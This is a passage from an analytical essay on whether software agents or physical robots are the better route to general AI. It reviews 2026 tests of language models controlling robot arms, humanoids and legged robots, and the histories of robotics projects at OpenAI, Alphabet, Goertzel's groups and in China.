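| GPT-3 | No | Yes | No | Broad knowledge, unreliable answers |
| Leading agents of late 2026 | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Software tasks of a day or more, new mathematics |

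The comparison is rough because the newer systems also used vastly more computing power, but it suggests that agents get their breadth mainly from training on text and their reliability mainly from practice on tasks that a program can score. Systems that had access to services without either kind of training were useful but narrow. The acceleration that Epoch AI measured also fits this explanation, since developers had trained models on text for years before progress sped up.

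Developers downloaded most of the training text from the internet, and a model can train on that copy offline, without interacting with any internet service.

Internet services probably help an agent more after it has been trained. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, Claude Opus 5.0 often found public datasets that resembled the hidden test and used them to measure its progress. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. When the researchers made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it also searched the literature much more widely. It was 1.38 times as efficient, though the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18. The extra thinking may have helped more than the extra reading.

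If software agents gained most of their ability from text and private practice, their advantage over robots is smaller than it first appeared, because a robot's model can start from the same text and practise privately in a simulator. Software still has the advantage that its practice environments can be exact copies of the real ones. A program can also often check the result, which is still difficult for a task like folding a shirt.

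## Does ability transfer from software to robots, or from robots to general intelligence?

If software is the better place to start, models built without bodies should become able to control robots as they improve, with little training on robots. If robots are the route to general intelligence, experience controlling robots should make a model better at unrelated work, such as mathematics or programming.

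Etzioni argued for softbots on the assumption that what an agent learns in software is useful elsewhere. A kitchen is a hard test of that assumption because it is so different from UNIX. Brooks expects little to carry over. "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way," he told the journalist Samuel Greengard, whose article is quoted in the forum thread *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* Results from 2026 mostly contradict him, except on tasks that need precise contact.

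### Anthropic's robot tests

Berman and colleagues tested twelve language models on a range of control tasks. The simplest were toy problems, such as balancing a pendulum or keeping a ball in the air with pinball flippers. The researchers invented the pinball task because the models had probably read about the standard ones. The models also controlled a simulated arm in a kitchen, a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, which the researchers tested both in simulation and in a real office.

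There were four methods of control, though not every body was tested with all of them:

- In direct control, the model chose every force or movement itself.
- In code control, it wrote a Python program that read the sensors and moved the robot.
- In training, it designed the rewards and the network for a small policy, which then learned in simulation.
- In supervision, it gave instructions to a ready-made policy or corrected that policy's suggestions.

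The researchers paused the simulator between commands for the toy problems and for direct and code control of the legged robots. They didn't pause it for the arm, which doesn't fall over between commands.

| Body | Method of control | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm | Direct | 5.5% of attempts at kitchen tasks |
| Arm | Direct, with a pointer that measures distance | 32% on a smaller set of the tasks |
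| Humanoid | Direct, code or training | Never stood up from a collapsed pose |
| Four-legged robot | Code | Balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Four-legged robot | Steering a ready-made walking policy | 54 out of 100 on navigation tasks |

A typical kitchen task was to put a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and it had to work out for itself where the plate was. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5 per cent), and many models never succeeded. Newer models generally got further before they failed.

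Much of the difficulty was in locating things. The researchers added a red cross that a model could move around the gripper's camera image to find out which object lay under it and how far away that object was. On ten of the forty tasks, the cross raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 per cent. Depth maps, which contain similar information for the whole image, made little difference. When the models steered the four-legged robot, a compass reading helped most.

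Ready-made policies also helped. In one set of tests, a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct proposed each movement of the arm, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. Every language model succeeded far more often this way than by controlling the arm directly, but all did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because they overruled good suggestions.

On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, however, a few of the newer language models completed some, and Mythos Preview solved a sizeable share. The success rates are rough because each model had only 36 trials, but any success means the language model contributed something MolmoAct had not learned from robot data. This is the best evidence in the study that ability transfers from software to robots.

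The models were much weaker at keeping track of where they were. In the real office, none of them could steer the Go2 through one lap of the corridors. Some missed a turning, or continued as if the robot had turned when it hadn't. When a glass door reflected Grok 4.1 Fast's target, a table, the model sent the robot charging at the door until the researchers stopped it.

The models also learned little from long experience. When the researchers deleted all but the first ten turns and the most recent few from the record of each attempt at the kitchen tasks, most models did no worse. Practice runs helped the models plan a route along a simple L-shaped corridor, but on a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after twenty practice runs.

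### Letting the model write the program

The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes CaP-X, a framework that researchers at Nvidia and three universities built to measure how well language models write robot control programs. They tested twelve models on seven handling tasks, from lifting a cube to coordinating two arms. In a single attempt, no model wrote a program as reliable as one written by a person, even though writing programs should suit language models, which have had far more training in programming than in moving arms.

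Success depended heavily on which commands the model could use. If one command grasps and lifts an object, the model only has to put such commands in the right order. When the researchers removed these commands, the model had to find the object in the image, measure its distance, plan the grasp and calculate the joint angles, and success rates fell sharply.

The researchers recovered much of the loss with methods borrowed from software engineering. Their agent wrote nine candidate programs at once, combined them into one, and kept useful functions from earlier successes. After each step, a second model described in words what had changed in the scene. With only the low-level commands and no robot training, the agent matched or beat human-written programs on four of the seven tasks.

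Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, went further by using an unmodified agent built for software work. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 a task and the documentation for a simulator. The agent read the documentation, wrote a script, ran it, checked what went wrong and tried again, as it would when debugging a program. It solved 84.9 per cent of 120 tasks in LIBERO, a family of simulated robot-arm tasks. No model in Anthropic's direct-control test exceeded 5.5 per cent on tasks from the same family.

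The two tests differed in several ways. The simulator gave this agent the exact position of every object, so it didn't have to locate them by sight. The agent could also send the gripper to a chosen point and keep trying until the simulator reported success. The owner of a real robot would have to supply all of this. Still, the comparison suggests that these models had less trouble planning how to handle objects than finding out where they were.

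Even with exact positions, the agent struggled with the most precise jobs in a different set of tasks. It never managed to insert a peg into a hole, and it had trouble plugging in a charger. Tsui and colleagues attribute these failures to the need for accuracy finer than a centimetre.

### From a robot vacuum cleaner to a humanoid

In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran a test called Butter-Bench, in which language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner in an office. The robot could already drive, so the models only had to decide where it should go and what it should do there. The tasks were parts of an errand to bring someone butter, such as finding the right package and noticing that the person had moved. The best model scored 40 per cent, while people averaged 95 per cent. The models did worst at planning multi-step routes and understanding what people expected of them.

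GPT-6 Astra raised expectations when it came out in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents it as the leading model for computer use, software engineering and science, among other fields. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI robotics employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The picture was surprisingly good after five attempts.

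One successful painting is weak evidence, but other people soon ran repeated trials. According to a September 2026 report by the Chinese outlet Jiqizhixin, Astra used a real robot arm to put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. The model chose where the gripper should go, and conventional software worked out the joint angles. Both tasks require the model to recognise an object and move it to a target, but Astra failed at the close alignment that the puzzle piece also requires.

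Astra's successor did much better. XDOF, a robotics company, tests models on 16 tasks with pairs of real arms. It runs each task 30 times and can finish all 480 trials in a day on six robot stations. According to a November 2026 report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2 per cent. That is roughly 94 and 198 successes out of 480, so luck can't explain the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

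A humanoid is harder to control because it has to walk, look around and use two hands together. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models as coding agents on a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts in different rooms and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms, starting each one with only those files.

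GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. All the models walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. They did badly at household chores, getting five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher and no laundry into the washing machine.

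The test also measures a kind of learning, because the practice has to be useful in rooms the model hasn't seen. Success came mostly where a model could work out an answer and then make a few predictable movements. A piano key stays where it is and needs only a push, while a wet shirt can take any shape. (The laundry was simulated, so the simulator's treatment of cloth may have added to the difficulty.)

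RoboColiseum, another simulated test, shows the same division. According to the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan, four general models beat policies made for robots at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed one of those policies on general handling, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but picked it up awkwardly. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could evidently identify the handles, but it didn't use them until it was told to.

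General models are also becoming better at using camera images. In the CaP-X tests, adding raw images made the models' programs worse, and a written description of the scene worked better. Anthropic found this only with older models, while newer ones lost useful detail when a description replaced the image. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports an October test in which GPT-6 Astra steered a real two-armed robot using camera images. It succeeded 90 per cent of the time at a task that required selecting the right object, compared with 30 per cent for conventional control software. Each attempt cost about $5.

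### Did software skill do it?

These results support the software-first prediction only if the models learned from software and not from robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares models' robot control with their programming to look for the cause. Playground, which evaluates robot models, combines many benchmarks into one rating. Across 21 language models, those with better programming scores usually had higher robot ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that both rankings were the same. This is what one would expect if programming practice caused the improvement, but it doesn't prove that it did, because newer models tend to be better at everything.

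The newest leaders don't fit the pattern. On Playground's scale, a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points above what its programming scores predicted, which is equivalent to odds of

10^(382/400) ≈ 9 to 1

against a model of equal programming skill that followed the trend. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average programming percentile rose by 7 points and the robot rating by 317. Between two of Google's Gemini 4 models, programming rose by 20 points and the robot rating by only 70. General intelligence scores didn't explain the difference either.

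Playground believes that AI companies have started training their general models specifically for robots, though its public results can't confirm this. If so, the latest jump is better evidence of how fast a strong software model improves with robotics training than of transfer from software. That would still fit a software-first strategy, since the robot training came late, when the model was already very capable. But it would count against the stronger claim that robots can be left out altogether.

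The earlier models provide cleaner evidence of transfer, although their performance was unreliable. Berman and colleagues report that a general chat model with no robotics training could occasionally pick a plate off a counter and put it on a stove, or slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze with tools it had written or downloaded.

General models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every model designed for robots. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) reports a similar result from an Nvidia study, in which an agent using GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8 per cent of the time in simulation, compared with 51.0 per cent for specialised robot models. The article also reports that OpenAI has disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers into its general research and applied groups. O'Shei doubts that the simulated scores will hold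 up in factories, where robotics companies gather site-specific data that no general dataset contains.

Time and cost are other reasons for doubt. Playground reports that the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks in a benchmark with real robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, more time and money than a person would need.

### A reasoning model above a robot model

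Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. Gemini Robotics ER, the reasoning model, tracks the whole job, plans the next step and detects failures. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says that version 2 does this from continuous video, so it can detect mistakes as they happen instead of comparing snapshots afterwards. Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, controls the arms and hands. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes it as the company's most capable.

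Suppose a robot has to pack six different brackets into a box in a fixed order. The reasoning model has to track which ones are already in the box and identify the next. The vision-language-action model has to get that bracket out of a bin of loose parts without dropping it. If the bracket falls, the reasoning model can detect this and trigger another try.

The two models did a similar job at Mercedes-Benz. The Chinese outlet Ifeng Tech reported in November 2026 that a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. The test took place on working lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, and the success rate was 96 per cent. Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials it ran or how fast the line moved.

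More trials give a more precise estimate of the robot's success rate. If it succeeded in 24 of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be from 80 to nearly 100 per cent. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would be about 95 to 97 per cent. How often a robot needs help also depends on the speed of the line, so one that fails 4 per cent of the time may need frequent help on a fast line and hardly any on a slow one.

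In laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, Gemini Robotics 2.5 also had success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the previous model's, depending on the kind of task. The Chinese outlet Zhidongxi reports that success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0 to 93 per cent, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0 to 52 per cent. Such uneven scores are normal for these models. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid using the earlier Gemini Robotics 2 unscrewed a light bulb 92 per cent of the time but screwed one in only 36 per cent of the time.

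The Mercedes-Benz result doesn't show how much each model contributed, because the 96 per cent is for both models working together. But the design is consistent with the other tests. General models are good at deciding what to do and noticing when something has gone wrong. Training on robot data still helps most with the movements themselves, so Brooks has been mostly right about contact so far.

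### Does robot experience improve anything else?

A fair test of the robots-first prediction needs two copies of the same model. Researchers would train one on robot recordings and the other on the same amount of other data, then test both on tasks that involve no robot. Without the second copy, they couldn't tell whether a good reasoning score came from the robot recordings or from the rest of the model's training.

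Google's PaLM-E, which Driess and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to combine the two kinds of training. Its developers gave a large language model camera images and robot states alongside words, and trained it to plan for robots, answer questions about pictures and write captions. Training on general pictures and text made the model much better at planning for robots, which is transfer from software to robots. The largest version also set a record for answering questions about pictures that require outside knowledge, but most of its training data didn't come from robots, so the ordinary pictures are a likelier reason than the robot data.

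The training also reduced PaLM-E's language ability. The smallest version, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87 per cent of its measured ability to generate text, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost only 4 per cent. Either the robot data or learning to handle pictures at the same time could have caused the loss. A small project that can afford to train only small models therefore risks losing the most.

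A network forgets in this way because it stores its old and new abilities in the same numbers. Robot recordings come with short, repetitive sentences such as "pick up the cup", so when training adjusts the numbers to improve movements, nothing in the data penalises the model for getting worse at conversation.

The simplest remedy is to keep mixing ordinary text and pictures into the training. ChatVLA (2025) found that robot training had partly overwritten the links between images and words. The researchers taught their model to control a robot first, then gradually reintroduced questions about pictures. They also gave movement and understanding partly separate parts of the network. On a test of university-level questions with pictures, the model scored six times as high as an earlier robot model.

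Physical Intelligence, the company that makes π0, developed another method in 2025, called knowledge insulation. The company's models combine a language model with a separate part that generates movements. The movement part starts with random weights, so its early errors are large and would corrupt the language model if training passed them back. Knowledge insulation blocks the movement part's errors from reaching the language model. The language model instead learns about movement by predicting actions written as tokens, while it continues to train on ordinary data.

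These methods let a model learn to move without losing its language ability. The robots-first prediction also requires the model to end up better at something else than it would have been without the robot. PhysBrain 1.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, handles understanding, movement and the prediction of what will happen next in a single network. Le Fil Robotique's *DeepCybo PhysBrain 1.5 obtient un score de 72,5 sur 28 benchmarks* (2026) reports a score of 72.5 across 28 benchmarks. This shows that one network can have all these abilities, but not that learning to move improved its understanding.

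Robot training would most plausibly improve spatial reasoning, since a robot constantly has to judge distances and positions. Google reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 did better than the previous version on three spatial reasoning benchmarks, but changes other than the robot data may explain the improvement. In Andon Labs' vacuum cleaner test, extra training in embodied reasoning did not improve the scores of the models that had it, even though the test used a robot.

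Practice in a simple simulated world has improved general reasoning in at least one experiment. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on simple games such as Snake. The model became better at mathematics questions with diagrams and at questions from many university subjects, although the training contained no worked solutions or equations. It also kept its general ability to understand images.

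The robots-first view predicts this kind of gain, but the "body" here was a line of squares on a grid. If Snake is enough to produce the gain, it probably comes from the feedback rather than the body. A robot might still teach things that Snake can't, such as how objects slip and tip over.

CaP-X trained an open programming model, also with 7 billion parameters, by rewarding it whenever its code made a simulated robot succeed. The model's success at stacking cubes rose from 4 to 44 per cent, and it reached 76 per cent on a real arm without further training, presumably because the real test was easier. A team could test fairly cheaply whether this robot practice improves other abilities by giving the model ordinary programming and physics problems before and after the practice, and comparing it with a copy that had spent the same computing time on software tasks.

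## What happened to the projects that chose robots?

Several organisations have spent years trying to build general-purpose robots or to teach a machine through a body, though no laboratory has run a controlled experiment on whether robots lead to general intelligence. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both closed large robotics projects. Ben Goertzel's much smaller group moved between virtual pets, game characters and a talking robot. China's government is still investing in the idea.

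### Why OpenAI gave up its first robots

One of OpenAI's first announced goals was a robot that could do basic housework. The company planned to buy the robot and write only the software. It hoped the work would also produce general learning algorithms, so the robot was partly a tool for AGI research. The project led to a robot hand that turned a block and later a Rubik's cube. OpenAI closed its robotics team in October 2020, a year after announcing the cube result.

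Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, explained the decision in a 2021 podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?* His main reason was that robotics had no huge existing collection of data, comparable to internet text, for a model to learn from. The team had started out believing that robots could go very far by generating their own experience and learning from it by trial and reward. By 2021, Zaremba thought that pre-training, in which a model first learns from such a collection, gave the model "100X cheaper IQ points".

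Zaremba also thought a robot might need a model with a powerful understanding of video, which takes orders of magnitude more computing to process than text. The model would probably be so large that responding in real time would be difficult. He preferred to work in fields with one or two unsolved problems, and robotics had several.

Zaremba still believed in the team's approach and thought OpenAI would have continued if it had been a robotics company. He based his decision on the fastest way to AGI, which makes it a version of the practical argument against robots, though he blamed missing data more than slow experiments. Slow experiments also limit data. If a physical robot could practise as fast as a program, the team could have generated the missing data itself.

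Lukas Biewald, the interviewer, also asked what a robotics company should do. Zaremba said he would look for a large market that needed only fairly simple movements, hire many people to operate the robots, record a million attempts and train a model on them. Goldberg later gave similar advice, and several companies have since done much the same.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021) suggested that leaving robotics might eventually help OpenAI build robots. For example, a general system that understood video and game controllers might quickly learn to steer a robot remotely. Five years later, GPT-6 Astra was doing something similar with robot arms.

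### OpenAI's return to robotics

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told Bill Gates that the company had "started robots too early" but had always planned to come back, according to MSPoweruser's *We're advancing way too fast with AI*. It came back gradually, investing in the robot maker 1X in 2023 and starting work with another, Figure, in 2024. Figure ended that partnership in February 2025 to develop its own AI. By then OpenAI was rebuilding its own robotics team, although accounts differ on whether this began in 2024 or January 2025.

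The new team collected the kind of data that the old one had lacked. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) describes a laboratory in San Francisco with about 100 data collectors, where workers were training a robot arm to do household tasks. In the job advertisement *Operations Program Manager*, OpenAI sought a full-time manager to track downtime, operator productivity and the length of each work cycle, and to keep the workstations calibrated and repaired. The Toyota researchers had met the same causes of delay.

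On 31 May 2026, Altman publicly invited people to apply to OpenAI Robotics. By 19 September the company was advertising 27 robotics jobs, up from 11 in May, according to a September 2026 article on Huxiu. The openings included roles for a gear designer, supply-chain staff and a lawyer for the robotics business. OpenAI evidently meant to make robots as well as provide software for them.

In November, 166 days after Altman's announcement, OpenAI broke up its stand-alone robotics team. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that the researchers joined the main research group, while the hardware and applied robotics staff joined the division that makes OpenAI's products. The company told Shao that it wanted to speed up its robotics work and did not intend to abandon it. It is still developing a humanoid robot, which Altman hopes to show in 2027. According to Zhong Chen's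 2026 report for Zhidongxi, an OpenAI engineer said that 15 robotics jobs were still open, out of more than 800 across the company.

OpenAI explained that its general models had improved faster than it expected. At the start of 2026, its researchers had assumed that robots would need something built on Sora, the company's video generator, because a model that makes realistic video must have learned something about how objects move. Zaremba had suggested this as one of several solutions in 2021. General models such as GPT-6 Astra then turned out to be able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably now sees robotics as "no longer a special problem".

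An agent using Astra beat specialised robot models in Nvidia's simulated test, which provides some support for this view. Song Sihang reported in Huxiu in 2026 that the agent's score of 74.8 per cent depended on running Astra inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When Astra generated its answers directly, it scored 66.3 per cent, still well ahead of the specialised models. But people working in robotics told Song that GPT could not replace models made for robots, and the weak results on tasks that need precise contact suggest they are right for now.

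Financial pressure could also explain the decision. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the most recent quarter and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman had told staff the year before to drop "side quests", and the company had already shut down Sora. A company under this much pressure might merge a robotics team even if its general models were poor at controlling robots.

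OpenAI's history is better evidence about whether software should come before robots than about whether robots are useful. The company left robotics, focused on language models, and came back with a model that could do some robot tasks without being designed for them. This roughly fits the software-first argument. However, OpenAI also had far more money and computing power in 2026 than in 2020, and nobody knows what a robotics team with the same resources would have achieved.

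### Everyday Robots

Alphabet's project, Everyday Robots, had a more practical aim than OpenAI's. It belonged to X, Alphabet's laboratory for long-shot inventions. X describes the goal in *Everyday Robots* as an affordable robot that almost anyone could teach and that could help with nearly any job in a home or office. Hans Peter Brøndmo, who ran the project, said in *Inside Robotics at X* (Brøndmo, 2017) that robots are tools and that making impressive ones is not an end in itself. So the project didn't set out to build AGI, although a robot that could do nearly any household job would need much of the same ability.

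The team built a one-armed robot on wheels. It learned from human demonstrations, other robots' experience and simulation. Some skills carried over to similar jobs. X reports, for instance, that the team could use what a robot learned about opening doors to help it learn to push in chairs. By the end, the robots were tidying researchers' desks and sorting rubbish, according to Axios' *The slow road to smart robots*, which summarises Brøndmo's essay for *Wired*.

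Brøndmo recalls that Google's experts disagreed even about how to teach a robot to pick up an apple from a table. Some wanted to combine learning with hand-written procedures, which they thought would produce results soonest. Others, including Google co-founder Larry Page, wanted "end-to-end" learning, in which a robot gets a general task and a single learned system works out how to do it. Brøndmo came to believe that end-to-end learning would need data from "many, many thousands, maybe even millions of robots" before it could go beyond narrow tasks.

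The RT-1 demonstrations show how someone could arrive at such a number. Thirteen of the project's robots took 17 months to record them. At the same rate, those robots would have needed 1,700 months, or about 142 years, to record a hundred times as many. A fleet of 1,300 could have done it in 17 months, but Alphabet would have had to build and maintain the robots and pay people to operate them.

Brøndmo was probably right that robots needed far more data, but Generalist and other companies have since collected much of that data more cheaply by recording people. This weakens the case for building millions of robots first, though models still need some data from the robot they will control.

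Alphabet closed Everyday Robots in early 2023, after seven years. *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs* (Wessling, 2023) links the closure to wider job cuts at the company. X says the technology moved into DeepMind's robotics work and that the hardware and insights are still in use there.

In 2022, Google used the project's robots in another project called SayCan, which connected a language model to a set of learned skills. The language model estimated how useful each skill would be for a request, and a second network estimated how likely the skill was to succeed at that moment. The robot chose the skill with the highest product of the two estimates. If someone asked for help with a spilled drink, the robot would look for a sponge first, because it couldn't pick one up until one was within reach.

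In 2023, Google built RT-2 by taking a model already trained on web images and text and training it further on the RT-1 demonstrations. In 2025, it introduced Gemini Robotics, based on its general Gemini 2.0 model. Axios' *Google looks to give AI its arms and legs* (2025) describes a robot using Gemini Robotics to dunk a miniature basketball, a task it had not been trained for. Google therefore got closer to Page's end-to-end robot by starting with a general model and adding robot data, much as Zaremba had hoped would be possible once pre-training worked for robots.

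### How much does a closure prove?

The closure of a robotics project is weak evidence that robots are the wrong route to AGI, because many expensive projects close whether or not the idea behind them is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that such a project has a 90 per cent chance of closing within seven years if robots are a bad route, and a 70 per cent chance if they are a good one that somebody tried too early. A closure then multiplies the odds that robots are a bad route by

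0.90 / 0.70 ≈ 1.29.

Someone who began with even odds should move only from 50 to 56 per cent.

The reasons people give for closing a project are more informative than the closure itself, particularly when they go against the speaker's interests. Zaremba and Brøndmo were proud of the projects they led, yet both said robots lacked data. Amato and colleagues' debate shows that roboticists still argue about how much data they need, but few would deny there was a shortage in 2020. That shortage has eased a great deal, so the same projects might do better if they started today.

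Brøndmo also blamed impatience, writing that systems this complex need more time than start-up investors have usually been willing to give. This is a reason for a small project to be careful even if robots are a good route in the long run, because it could run out of money before the approach works.

### From virtual dogs to Hyperon

Ben Goertzel has tried several kinds of body with very little money. He was building a system called Novamente when he wrote his 2004 essay on post-embodied AI, and its first body was simulated. According to IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), he favoured virtual worlds because they spared developers the constant trouble with sensors and motors and let many researchers work together in the same environment.

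In 2007 and 2008, Novamente's developers used part of the system to control virtual dogs in Second Life, an online world where people meet as animated characters. A person could teach a dog a trick by demonstrating it and rewarding good attempts. This was a cheap way to study how a system learns from a teacher, but a trick like fetching a ball doesn't require much general intelligence.

OpenCog began in 2008 and took over some of Novamente's software. A group in Hong Kong later used OpenCog to control characters in a game world made of blocks, similar to Minecraft, where the system had to choose between goals and plan several steps ahead. The developers could make that world as simple as they liked, which helped them test one part of the system at a time, but the characters met few surprises as a result.

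OpenCog then moved into physical robots through Hanson Robotics, where Goertzel was chief scientist. The company makes robots with realistic faces, and its best known is Sophia. Sophia could run on different kinds of software, including scripts, a chatbot that selected from written replies, and experimental versions of OpenCog. Audiences usually couldn't tell which software they were hearing. Sophia brought the project far more publicity than a virtual dog could. But a good conversation with the robot was poor evidence about OpenCog, because a person might have written the lines.

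Goertzel's current system, Hyperon, is a redesign of OpenCog. *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* describes Hyperon's main parts. The Atomspace stores different kinds of knowledge as a network of connected items. Programs written in a language called MeTTa work on that network, and a reasoning engine draws uncertain conclusions from it. Another component decides which items deserve more computing time. In 2004, Goertzel worried about whether facts from language would connect with facts from perception. His 2026 list of what AGI needs still includes a way for linguistic, symbolic and quantitative knowledge to work together without losing anything when one kind is translated into another.

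He says the infrastructure exists in an "early but scalable form", but the full human-level design still has to be built on top of it. The most practical product he mentions is OmegaClaw, a software agent that adds Hyperon's long-term memory and symbolic reasoning to a language model. He lists robotics only as one possible business, alongside medicine and software development. After trying virtual animals, games and robots, the project is now putting much of its effort into a software agent.

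Goertzel thinks human-level AGI could arrive within 12 to 18 months, though he says it could easily take 36 to 48. His forecast warrants caution because the title of the 2008 article would have put the singularity in 2017, and his post gives no test results for Hyperon or OmegaClaw. He also argues that language models are reaching their limits and that their reasoning over long tasks is improving slowly. METR's measurements suggest that performance on long tasks is improving quickly, at least in software.

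The slow progress of Novamente and OpenCog is hard to attribute to their use of bodies. Goertzel's group changed its environment several times while also trying to build an unusually complicated reasoning system, mostly with small grants and volunteers. The changes must have taken time, since each new body needed its own software to connect it to the rest of the system. But the group might have progressed just as slowly if it had worked only with text.

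### China's bet on embodied AI

China offers a much better-funded test. Chinese policymakers want robots, drones and vehicles to make the economy more productive, and they also see embodied AI as a path to AGI, according to *China's Embodied AI*, a December 2025 report by Hannas, Chang, Weber and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Most large American companies have instead treated language models and their extensions as the most promising path.

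The reasoning is that intelligence develops when a body, a brain and an environment interact. This is close to what Brooks believed, but the Chinese version includes virtual bodies. At the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, for example, a team led by Song-Chun Zhu created Tong Tong, a virtual child that lives in a simulated home and can set itself tasks such as wiping up spilled milk. Zhu has argued that general intelligence should come from doing many tasks with little data, the opposite of training a language model on most of the internet.

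China's national and local governments both support the work. CSET reports that coastal cities and provinces have large innovation centres for embodied AI, linked to leading universities and technology companies. In March 2025, China's planning agency announced a state-backed fund that aims to attract about 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) over 20 years. The fund covers robots, AI and several other technologies, so its total doesn't show how much China will spend on embodied AI.

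By late 2026, the economic half of the plan was doing well. AgiBot had built thousands of robots, and those from Unitree, another Chinese company, had become common research equipment. The 15-minute walking experiment, the VIRAL project and Anthropic's robot tests all used Unitree machines. DeepSeek, best known for language models, spent about 141 million yuan (around $20 million) on shares when Unitree went public, according to Song. But growth can also be a sign of too much investment. In November 2025, the planning agency itself warned that China had more than 150 humanoid robot companies, many of them making very similar products.

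There is much less evidence that robots lead to AGI. Sales of thousands of robots show that factories, laboratories and other customers want them, or that governments are willing to subsidise them, but not that training a system through a body improves its reasoning on unrelated tasks. So far the models at the top of Playground's robot index are general American ones, which suggests that abilities are transferring mostly from general models to robots. China's policy is still young, though, and a large supply of cheap robots would be very useful if physical experience turns out to be what AI systems lack.

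Hannas and his co-authors recommend that the United States and its allies test China's claims and consider broader approaches to AGI. This advice is sensible for governments, which can afford to support several approaches at once.

### Are humanoids the right robots?

Much of the new investment goes into robots shaped like people. Some academics think the human shape is good for research but a poor choice for most practical jobs. In AIhub's *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?* (2026), a discussion among AI researchers, Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin describes rapid progress at RoboCup, an international robot football competition. He credits better hardware, better algorithms and walking policies learned in simulation. The 2026 event had 55 humanoid teams and a demonstration match with eleven robots on each side. From 2028, all RoboCup football will be for humanoids.

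Yet Biswas also says that humanoids are "rarely the correct solution for an application". The usual argument for them is that they could take over a person's job without anyone rebuilding the workplace, because stairs, doors and tools already suit the human body. Biswas replies that this assumes a humanoid that works properly, and none does yet. To move a block, a robot on a stable wheeled base mainly has to plan positions. A humanoid also has to plan forces, speeds and accelerations to avoid falling over, which makes the problem much harder.

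Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol would rather have many robots of different shapes, each suited to its own job, that together could do what a person does. She still welcomes the interest in humanoids because other robots can use some of the resulting technology. For some jobs, parts of the human body are a disadvantage. Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen gave the example of Douglas Bader, a British fighter pilot who had lost his legs and could withstand high acceleration better as a result.

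O'Shei's point that general datasets lack factory data comes from Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT. If Tedrake is right, a company with wheeled machines already at work could have an advantage over one still teaching a humanoid to walk, as Goldberg's parcel sorters suggest.

The strongest recent argument for giving robots a human shape is that video of people is much easier to use as training data if the robot's hand has similar fingers. This supports only human-like hands, which a laboratory can attach to an arm on a bench, so a team studying how a machine learns from touching and moving objects doesn't need a robot with legs.

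## What can an open AGI project do with a small budget?

An open AGI project publishes its code and designs, and many of its contributors are volunteers who have never met. It has little money, so it needs people elsewhere to check its work and add to it. They can do that only if they can reproduce its experiments.

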